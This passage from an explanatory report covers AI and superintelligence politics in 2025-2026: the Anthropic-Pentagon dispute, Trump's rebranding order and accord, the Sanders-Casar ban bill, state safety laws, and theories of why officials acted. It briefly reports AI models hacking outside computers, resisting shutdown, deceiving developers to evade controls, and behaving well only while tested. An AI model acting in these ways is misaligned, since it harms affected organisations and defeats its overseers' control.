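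Project Meridian, which Hegseth announced in the same speech, has a stronger personal connection to singularitarian thought. Musk leads it with Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. They are to map the future of warfare, find gaps in American capabilities and propose solutions by 28 January 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth said the purpose was to "identify the domains that we must conquer and capabilities we must master", which could include AGI but does not have to.

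Musk said in July that the singularity had arrived, and the Pentagon has since asked him to advise it on the next war. This directly links singularitarian thought to the military, but Musk is also an obvious choice because SpaceX launches many of the Pentagon's satellites. Business Standard's *What Project Meridian, led by Musk and Palmer Luckey, means* (2026) raises a possible conflict of interest. Both men run companies that sell to the armed forces, and a recommendation to buy more satellites, AI or autonomous weapons would benefit those companies whether or not the advisers expected superintelligence.

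### Anthropic's two conditions

The January strategy also set off the most serious conflict so far between an AI company and the American military. Hegseth had ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every AI services contract within 180 days. Anthropic already had a contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was the first leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. But the company prohibited customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to drop either restriction.

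Amodei gave his reasons in a public statement on 26 February 2026. The government can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and contacts, and he argued that AI could automatically combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, across the whole population. He said a promise to obey the law was not enough because the law had not caught up with that ability. He also argued that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without a person. He thought such weapons might one day be essential to national defence, and offered to help make them more reliable.

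Pentagon officials replied that they had no wish to do either. Mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, they said, and the department had its own rules on autonomous weapons. They objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. There is a good case for this view, because officers cannot easily plan around a supplier that may object in the middle of a crisis, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But a company can normally refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the department was free to buy from somebody else.

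Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the conditions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which kept defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Congress had written the laws behind the designation mainly to keep out suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage.

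Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations on 26 March, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore work with civilian agencies again but remained excluded from Pentagon contracts.

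The dispute was still unresolved in May, when the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with seven other companies. Okaz's *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Reflection. The Pentagon called Claude's supplier a risk that year, but by May the military had used the model with Maven, its system for finding targets, in the war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

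Anthropic gave up a lucrative customer while its competitors signed, apparently out of conviction, but it is hard to tell which conviction. Its condition on weapons was based on how unreliable current models were, so an engineer who thought AGI was centuries away could have insisted on it too. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Maven on ordinary moral grounds, and Google let the contract lapse.

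Expectations about powerful AI probably mattered more for the condition on surveillance. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published a month before the break, Amodei had warned that very capable AI could let a government, even a democratic one, watch and control its whole population. He had called domestic mass surveillance a line that democracies must not cross. Civil liberties groups make similar demands without expecting superintelligence, but Amodei distrusted existing law specifically because of what AI would soon make possible.

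The same expectations had also led Anthropic to work with the Pentagon, because Amodei wanted democracies to have powerful AI before dictatorships did. OpenAI's leaders expect superintelligence at least as soon, yet OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted all lawful uses and said that existing law and its own technical controls would prevent the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Expecting AGI does not determine which of these contracts a company will sign. That expectation probably made Anthropic's leaders more stubborn about surveillance, but the companies also chose differently because they did not trust the government to the same extent.

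### AGI in the *PLA Daily*

The best public evidence that Chinese officers have thought about AGI, as distinct from faster or more widespread AI, is "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", a full-page article in the *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, on 21 January 2025. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, both worked at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and had been chief designer of the PLA's first large computer system for war games. He was far more prominent than Chen Hanghui, the instructor who had written about a battlefield singularity in 2016.

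Chinese texts on this topic are often ambiguous, because *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Rong and Hu spelled the phrase out once and then used the English letters "AGI", which their editor defined as intelligence on a par with that of humans. They contrasted AGI with present-day AI, which many people thought could only improve existing weapons. They argued that AGI would be different, partly because it would speed up scientific and technological progress. This is close to Good's idea, though they did not describe machines that design better machines.

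They were more worried than enthusiastic. They thought AGI might prevent some wars by reducing miscalculation, but it could also make leaders overconfident, and if it favoured the attacker, each side would have a reason to strike first. As a deterrent, a machine that needed permission to fire would frighten an enemy less, but letting it fire without permission would hand it decisions about life and death. They cited Hinton's remark that he knew of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one, and asked whether people could supervise a superintelligent machine at all. They wanted AI to stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values. In the near term, they wrote, China should learn to work with AGI and guard against a surprise attack by an adversary that had it.

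These are recognisably the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which Rong and Hu seem to have encountered through Western scientists and writers. The article shows that such ideas had reached a senior level of the PLA. It also shows that editors at the PLA's newspaper, who check what they print against the party's positions, considered them suitable for soldiers to read.

Rong and Hu's article appeared on page 7, in a discussion column on intelligentized warfare that had run to more than 70 instalments by 2023. Much of it consists of questions they left open. An editor cautioned in a note underneath that whenever people think they have covered 90% of the way to general AI, they find they have barely covered 10%. The article does not establish doctrine, because it does not tell commanders how to organise, train or fight.

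Later Chinese military writing, in 2025 and 2026, dealt mostly with practical uses of AI, such as putting DeepSeek's models to work and connecting sensors to commanders, and no visible series of articles on AGI followed. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and sets no date for AGI. Secret military plans could look different. But Rong and Hu's article offers little support for the claim that China's army was racing towards AGI, because they spent most of their page asking whether anyone could control the technology.

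## The US government and superintelligence in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American politicians used the word "superintelligence" in two incompatible ways. President Trump issued an order that made it the executive branch's name for AI of every kind, and he promised to encourage the technology. The order took effect but did not change the legal definition of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas used the word roughly as Bostrom had, for machines that surpass people, and introduced a bill to ban them, which has not passed. Arguments about superintelligence had more practical effect in California, New York and Illinois, which passed safety laws for the largest models.

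### A new name for the same technology

Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since the launch of his AI Action Plan in July 2025. That December he suggested "supreme intelligence" instead, according to Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026). On 19 September 2026 he asked his followers on the social network Truth Social to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. Three days later he told the UN General Assembly that all American documents would say "super intelligence" from then on, and promised to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concludes from the speech that he did not know "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning.

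That is hard to establish, because the heads of Meta and OpenAI had been using the word in public for more than a year. But the names Trump considered earlier suggest that he wanted a more flattering adjective, and that he borrowed at most the word, not Bostrom's concept.

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprints in full. In section 1 he argued that the name "artificial intelligence" no longer fits because today's leading systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they named the field 70 years ago. In section 3 he gave the new name to everything that US law already defines as AI. The law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. That includes a spam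 filter, which predicts which emails are junk. Trump's reason for the change therefore applies to only a few of the systems he renamed.

Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They do not have to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) advises companies that the order changes very little for now, because it imposes no duties on them and carries no penalties.

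Trump's instruction to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, could matter more. It gave him 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence that reflects the abilities described in section 1. Kratsios does not have to publish the proposal, and no public version is known. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still quoted the old definition on 6 December. If Congress replaced the existing definition with one limited to the most capable systems, laws that now cover all AI might stop applying to ordinary software. Adding a separate definition instead would avoid this and give "super intelligence" a meaning closer to its usual one.

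Trump said his motive was accuracy, telling the UN that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. News organisations reported a different motive, to improve the public image of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity bills and lost jobs. Hendrix sees the change as part of Trump's wish to dominate, and quotes his remark that "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins" and that there will probably be no second place. Trump was discussing a new website for looking up government information, though Aschenbrenner might have written the same about an intelligence explosion.

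Few people outside the executive branch had to use Trump's new term, and many did not. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies on 30 September to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The Washington Post found that only one in 12 posts about AI by Republican politicians used the new term, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* (2026). On 28 November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The commission would probably need a formal rulemaking process and might face a free-speech lawsuit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

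### The accord with six companies

On the day he signed the order, Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign.

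In this one-page document, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

- They will monitor what their models can do during training and use, especially in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and make sure that the models do not break into computer systems unintentionally.
- An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it as well.
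- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up these terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." They are more specific than the promises Biden obtained from seven companies in 2023, particularly on outside audits, and they resemble the first of the three steps Amodei had proposed earlier that month. But the companies did not accept any limit on the pace of development, which was his main concern.

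Nobody can enforce the accord directly. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that each company chooses its own auditor and that the signatories have not agreed on a common way to test models. Arnold & Porter see some indirect ways to enforce the accord. If a company broke its public promise, a regulator could accuse it of deceiving consumers or, if its shares are publicly traded, of misleading investors. Customers could also write the four layers into their contracts.

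OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. That was reason enough for the accord's promise of better monitoring, even without a belief in a coming intelligence explosion.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar cited those break-ins as grounds for a much stricter proposal. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and presented it again on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech at the UN, with a different description of what it would ban. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their 23 September press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal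 Agency*, covered only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains.

| Definition | What counts as superintelligence | A spam filter | The best models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Anything US law defines as AI | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | No | Arguably |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | Exceeds people across most domains | No | Depends on which people |
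| Bostrom | Greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field | No | No |

The first wording would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence. The second is narrower, but Sanders and Casar did not say whether they were comparing machines with a typical person or an expert. The best models can already answer questions about law, medicine and mathematics far better than a typical person, but still fail at much of the work that experts do.

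In both versions, a system would also count as superintelligent if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. This criterion comes directly from the literature on superintelligence. It is much harder to test than performance on an exam because, as Bostrom had warned, such a machine might behave well during tests.

The sponsors also want to act on precursor traits, which are dangerous abilities that a system might have before anyone would call it superintelligent. Their list includes resisting a command to shut down, hacking without authorisation, helping to make biological or chemical weapons, and developing new AI in place of human researchers. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor the leading models and supervise the removal of such abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would have to pause advanced AI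 development until the department was running and had set rules for safety and model reviews.

A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that a court case could force the company to dissolve and stop doing business permanently.

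To show that the danger is real, the sponsors point out that existing models have got around restrictions, hacked into computers, created new viruses and automated AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises the serious objection that AI already in use therefore has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors could reply that the department would have such abilities removed and leave the rest of the model in use. But nobody knows how to remove an ability reliably without damaging others. Some of these abilities are also useful, because a model that can find security flaws for hackers can also find them for the companies that need to fix them.

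In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), who had rejected Altman's and Musk's announcements of the singularity, opposed a permanent ban by one country. Vinge had expected rivals to exploit such a ban. Marcus supported an AI agency and was open to a temporary pause, even for several years, until people better understood how to regulate and align AI. Sanders and Casar partly anticipated his objection to a ban by one country by making it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. By contrast, Kratsios, from Trump's administration, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that could hold the technology back, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*.

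Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. Even if a later Congress passed it, Trump could veto it, and supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill anyway. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

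### A ban on the feedback loop

In September, Casar singled out recursive self-improvement as a critical target of the bill. In November, he called a narrower ban on it a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Recursive self-improvement is the central step in Good's argument, and banning it would go far beyond Brad Sherman's 2003 clause.

Under a narrower ban, inspectors could look at what a company's AI systems do and who directs them. They would not need to decide whether a model was more intelligent than a person, or wait until it was. Ordinary uses of AI, such as medical research or office work, could continue.

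A rule against recursive self-improvement is hard to define. Casar's description covers only work that AI does without human input. A company could fall outside it by having an employee approve each change, a step Altman suggested in 2015, even if the employee approved hundreds a day and understood few of them. A stricter rule might limit the share of research that AI does, but Congress would have to choose the share and companies would have to measure it honestly. A ban on all AI help with AI research would be simpler, but it would stop programmers from using tools they already rely on.

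Even a moderate limit would be expensive for the companies. Anthropic had told investors in October that its business plan depended on closing this loop. A law that kept the loop open would hurt Anthropic much more than the accord Amodei signed.

### Three states and catastrophic risk

State legislators have had more success with less ambitious rules. California's began with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction the year before, co-sponsored it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that took effect in January 2026.

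SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the most duties, including publishing a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

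That last possibility comes from arguments about superintelligence, and so do two other parts of the law. Developers must report it if a model deceives them to get around their controls, when this happens outside a test and increases catastrophic risk. They must also assess the danger from models they use only internally. Product law usually applies only once a company sells something, but an intelligence explosion would probably start with a model a laboratory kept for its own research. A legislator who took Good's argument seriously would therefore want to cover such models.

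The rest of SB 53 resembles rules in other industries. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, the same deadline American drug companies have for reporting serious and unexpected side effects. Employees who warn of dangers have legal protection, as they do in finance and aviation. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, the same time the state's financial regulator gives banks to report a cyberattack. The legislature had voted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that ban out of the law when she signed it in December 2025, and brought the text closer to California's. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, which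 also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July.

None of the three states requires a licence to train a model or limits how capable it may be. Companies largely write their own safety frameworks, and their main legal risk comes from ignoring them or hiding an incident. Someone who expected superintelligence within two years would consider this far too weak. But legislators worried only about familiar harms would probably have written something more like Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems in jobs, housing and loans, with no reason to set a threshold of 10^26 operations or ask about deceptive models. The argument about catastrophic risk therefore seems to have changed what these laws cover, while most of their methods came from ordinary regulation.

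The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a later federal proposal that defines "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "large frontier developer", terms that also appear in California's law.

### What voters want

Politicians had electoral reasons to do something about AI in 2026. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and that 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Quinnipiac also found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a result that Our World in Data included in a comparison of surveys that November. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of respondents, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly.

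Trump responded to this mood with a new name and a voluntary accord, but kept his policy of rapid development, so he was not following voters on the pace of AI. At most, he responded to them by trying to change how they felt about the technology.

Public opinion explains the Sanders-Casar bill better, but not completely. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found in May 2023 that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, yet Congress had not passed a law to prevent that. People who tell pollsters they fear extinction may still vote based on electricity prices. Sanders had addressed such immediate worries earlier, publishing a report in October 2025 on the jobs that AI might destroy and calling in December for a halt to new data centres.

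Sanders and Casar's proposal to ban superintelligence had come from the Future of Life Institute, and voters' worries about jobs and electricity do not explain it. In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. The institute also commissioned a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. It had an interest in that result, but the statement shows that people worried about superintelligence were calling for a ban almost a year before Sanders and Casar proposed one.

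Voters probably made it safer for politicians to propose strict rules, and possible 2028 presidential candidates hurried to publish their own AI plans in September. But Casar's choice for the next Congress is hard to explain by polls alone. He gave priority to recursive self-improvement, which few voters would have known by name, although jobs and data centres were much more familiar complaints.

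## Belief, profit, rivalry or evidence: what explains the decisions

Many of the decisions described so far have several possible causes, and the documents alone seldom show which mattered most. Casar, for example, may have learned about recursive self-improvement from the Future of Life Institute or from Anthropic, which had started to publish figures on how much of its research AI does, and his proposal would look the same either way. Belief in a coming superintelligence best explains some unusual promises and contract terms that AI companies adopted between 2014 and 2019, along with a few clauses in later laws. Profit and rivalry explain most of the spending, and help to explain why companies later dropped several of the promises. Since about 2023, AI has also improved so quickly that an official could come to expect superintelligence without having met a singularitarian.

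### Belief

The broadest case that belief explains these decisions is "The TESCREAL bundle", which Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argue that engineers usually build a system for a purpose, which determines what they test. Nobody can list everything an AGI should be able to do, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. Gebru and Torres ask why so many laboratories have nevertheless made AGI their goal.

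Gebru and Torres attribute the decisions to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through the universe, Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and longtermists hold that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace all seven back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, whose members also wanted to improve the human species and ranked people by intelligence. They argue that the movement's discriminatory attitudes survive among people building AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid accountability for the harm they do now.

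In 2010, general intelligence was a strange goal for a company, and Legg's interest in superintelligence is the best explanation of why DeepMind pursued it. The goal is less puzzling now, because a single model that can write code, answer legal questions and summarise medical papers turned out to be an excellent product.

The historical link to eugenics is real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins don't explain why someone acted on it sixty years later. In the emails made public through Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's founders discussed Google, extinction, money and who would be in control, and heredity does not come up in the exchanges described here. Gebru and Torres could reply that people rarely mention attitudes they have absorbed without noticing. That may be true, but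 the emails would still not be evidence for their claim.

Critics also object that the label groups opponents together. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh made this complaint in 2023 about earlier versions of the argument. They compared the argument to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that many futurists had been socialists or social democrats. The label also covers opposing views on AI. Yudkowsky wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, while Andreessen calls deaths caused by slowing it down a form of murder. A defender of the label can fairly answer that both men think AGI may be the most important invention in history. That belief explains why both care so much, but not why one wants to stop and the other to accelerate, which is the choice a government or board has to make.

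*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, examines four of the movement's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It concludes that they reinforce one another. A student might find the arguments on a forum, get advice on a career in AI safety, win a prize for an essay, and later take a job at a company or think tank. This is a convincing account of how a small community came to have members in so many institutions, and the fellows whom Open Philanthropy paid for in Washington fit it well. But the study is qualitative and has no comparison group of similar offices without such members, so it is much better evidence of contact and shared ways of thinking than of changed decisions.

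Fisher and Severini describe a mechanism that requires no shared ideology beyond the expectation that AGI is inevitable and that whoever builds it first will gain an enormous advantage. Anyone who expects this has a strong reason to hurry, and hurrying makes AGI more likely. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, illustrates the same kind of effect with a bank run, in which customers who fear that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. He uses "social singularity" for the upheaval that people could cause just by expecting a technological singularity.

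Altman's 2015 email to Musk closely fits this account, since he reasoned that AGI was coming anyway and that someone other than Google should get there first. The account also explains how people who don't hold the belief can still act on it, just as a customer who knows a bank is sound has good reason to withdraw money during a run. Kevin Scott at Microsoft, for example, did not need to expect AGI to worry about falling behind companies that did.

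The mechanism explains less about believers who held back. In 2018, OpenAI promised to help a rival that was close to AGI instead of trying to beat it. In September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The companies most publicly open to slowing down therefore included several whose leaders expected superintelligence soonest. However, Fisher and Severini's account fits these companies' behaviour better than their statements. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down.

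### Profit

A cynic would say that executives predict superintelligence because the prediction brings in money. Belsunces Gonçalves develops a more careful version of this theory, calling the promise of AGI "deep hype" because it is too vague and distant to check, which keeps investors interested. A vague promise also survives failure more easily than a specific one. If a company promises a new kind of insulin and the drug doesn't work, it has little left to sell, but a company that promises general intelligence can change its product and go on making the same promise.

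Belsunces Gonçalves describes the executives' forecasts as "sociotechnical fictions" rather than simply as lies. These are imagined futures that others don't recognise as fiction because they come from people inside science and technology. Such stories are easier to produce than facts, and they can help to create what they describe by attracting the engineers and capital to build it. He thinks venture capital is especially suited to them because investors in start-ups already bet on products that don't exist. When the product is supposed to protect humanity's future, investors can present a risky bet as a moral duty.

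James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, made a more political version of the argument in a December 2025 essay for *Noema*. He argued that prophecies of superintelligence serve the powerful by drawing attention to a hypothetical machine and away from the people who own and control the existing ones.

Part of O'Sullivan's argument can be tested, at least on the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants and published the results in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased worry about catastrophe but did not reduce worry about immediate harms such as bias. Participants worried much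 more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which a person has a fixed amount of concern and worrying about extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about politics. Reading a few headlines is a small intervention, and legislators, unlike survey participants, can hold only so many hearings and pass only so many bills, so a senator who worries about both extinction and discrimination may have time to legislate on only one.

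Deep hype has a harder time with recent forecasts, because many of them were specific enough to check. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, and had himself argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he had an interest in the answer. But he also reports his own misses:

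| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

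Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated AI more than researchers did. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd thinks someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

So the executives' short-term forecasts were better than those of people with nothing to sell. This makes it harder to assume a forecast is false just because the forecaster profits from it. Investors who believed Brockman in 2018, when he said AGI might arrive within ten years, were not obviously foolish. But this record doesn't completely refute Belsunces Gonçalves, because his subject is the promise to transform civilisation, and Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

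METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report understated how much AI development was accelerating, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company using fear of self-improving AI to sell shares would be more likely to exaggerate the acceleration. But a risk report has to reassure regulators and customers, so Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to understate it.

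Profit is most convincing as an explanation of why companies dropped their commitments. OpenAI removed its cap on profits when the cap came close to limiting what its first investors could earn. The AGI clause in its agreement with Microsoft caused little trouble while AGI seemed remote, but became a nuisance for both companies as revenue grew. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when competitors were close behind and a pause would have been expensive. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders gave reasons related to AGI, such as the number of companies now working on it. Those reasons may have been sincere, but in each case they led to the decision that investors preferred.

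### Rivalry

Many scholars of international relations would expect a race over AI even if nobody had heard of the singularity. John Mearsheimer set out the reasoning in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). No authority stands above states to protect them, every great power has some ability to attack, and no government can be sure what another intends. The safest course is to be stronger than everyone else, so a government will pursue any technology that might shift the balance of power and assume its rivals are doing the same.

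Rivalry has often been enough to prompt American investment in technology. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and by the following February the United States had created the agency that became DARPA. American officials did not need a theory about humanity's destiny in space to do so. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme of 1983 is an even closer comparison, because rivalry and military usefulness were reason enough to spend heavily on AI.

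But states do not race to develop every military technology. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, partly because his advisers thought they added little to America's nuclear deterrent. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after both countries signed a 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who describes a new military technology as an open door that people may or may not walk through. Rivalry gives a government a reason to compete, but officials still have to judge which technologies are worth competing over, and beliefs about AI can affect that judgement.

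Singularitarian belief isn't needed to explain the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, since Hegseth justified it by the usefulness of existing models. Rivalry with China also explains most of the 2022 export controls. It is a weaker explanation for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI. Ordinary rivalry would have led the commissioners to ask for more of what China was visibly doing, such as building factories and training engineers.

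Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China is as hard to explain by rivalry as by belief, since a government concerned only with relative power would probably have refused. Revenue is the simpler explanation.

### Evidence from the technology

Officials may also have come to expect superintelligence simply because they watched AI improve. In 2016 the White House could cite decades of failed predictions as a reason for doubt, but ten years later AI companies could point to their own research departments as evidence of progress.

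Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. An October securities filing put the share for September above 90%. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

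Two of Anthropic's tests are more informative. In one, Claude had to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Anthropic's best model made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In the other, a test of judgement, Anthropic asked Claude what it would have done next at 129 moments when the company's researchers had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researchers' choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the 64% doesn't show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had gone wrong.

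Anthropic later tried to measure how much of its research AI was leading. It used a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, which ranges from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached that level by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None had reached the highest level. Anthropic based the figures on its own records, such as internal messages, and said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to let outside evaluators monitor them.

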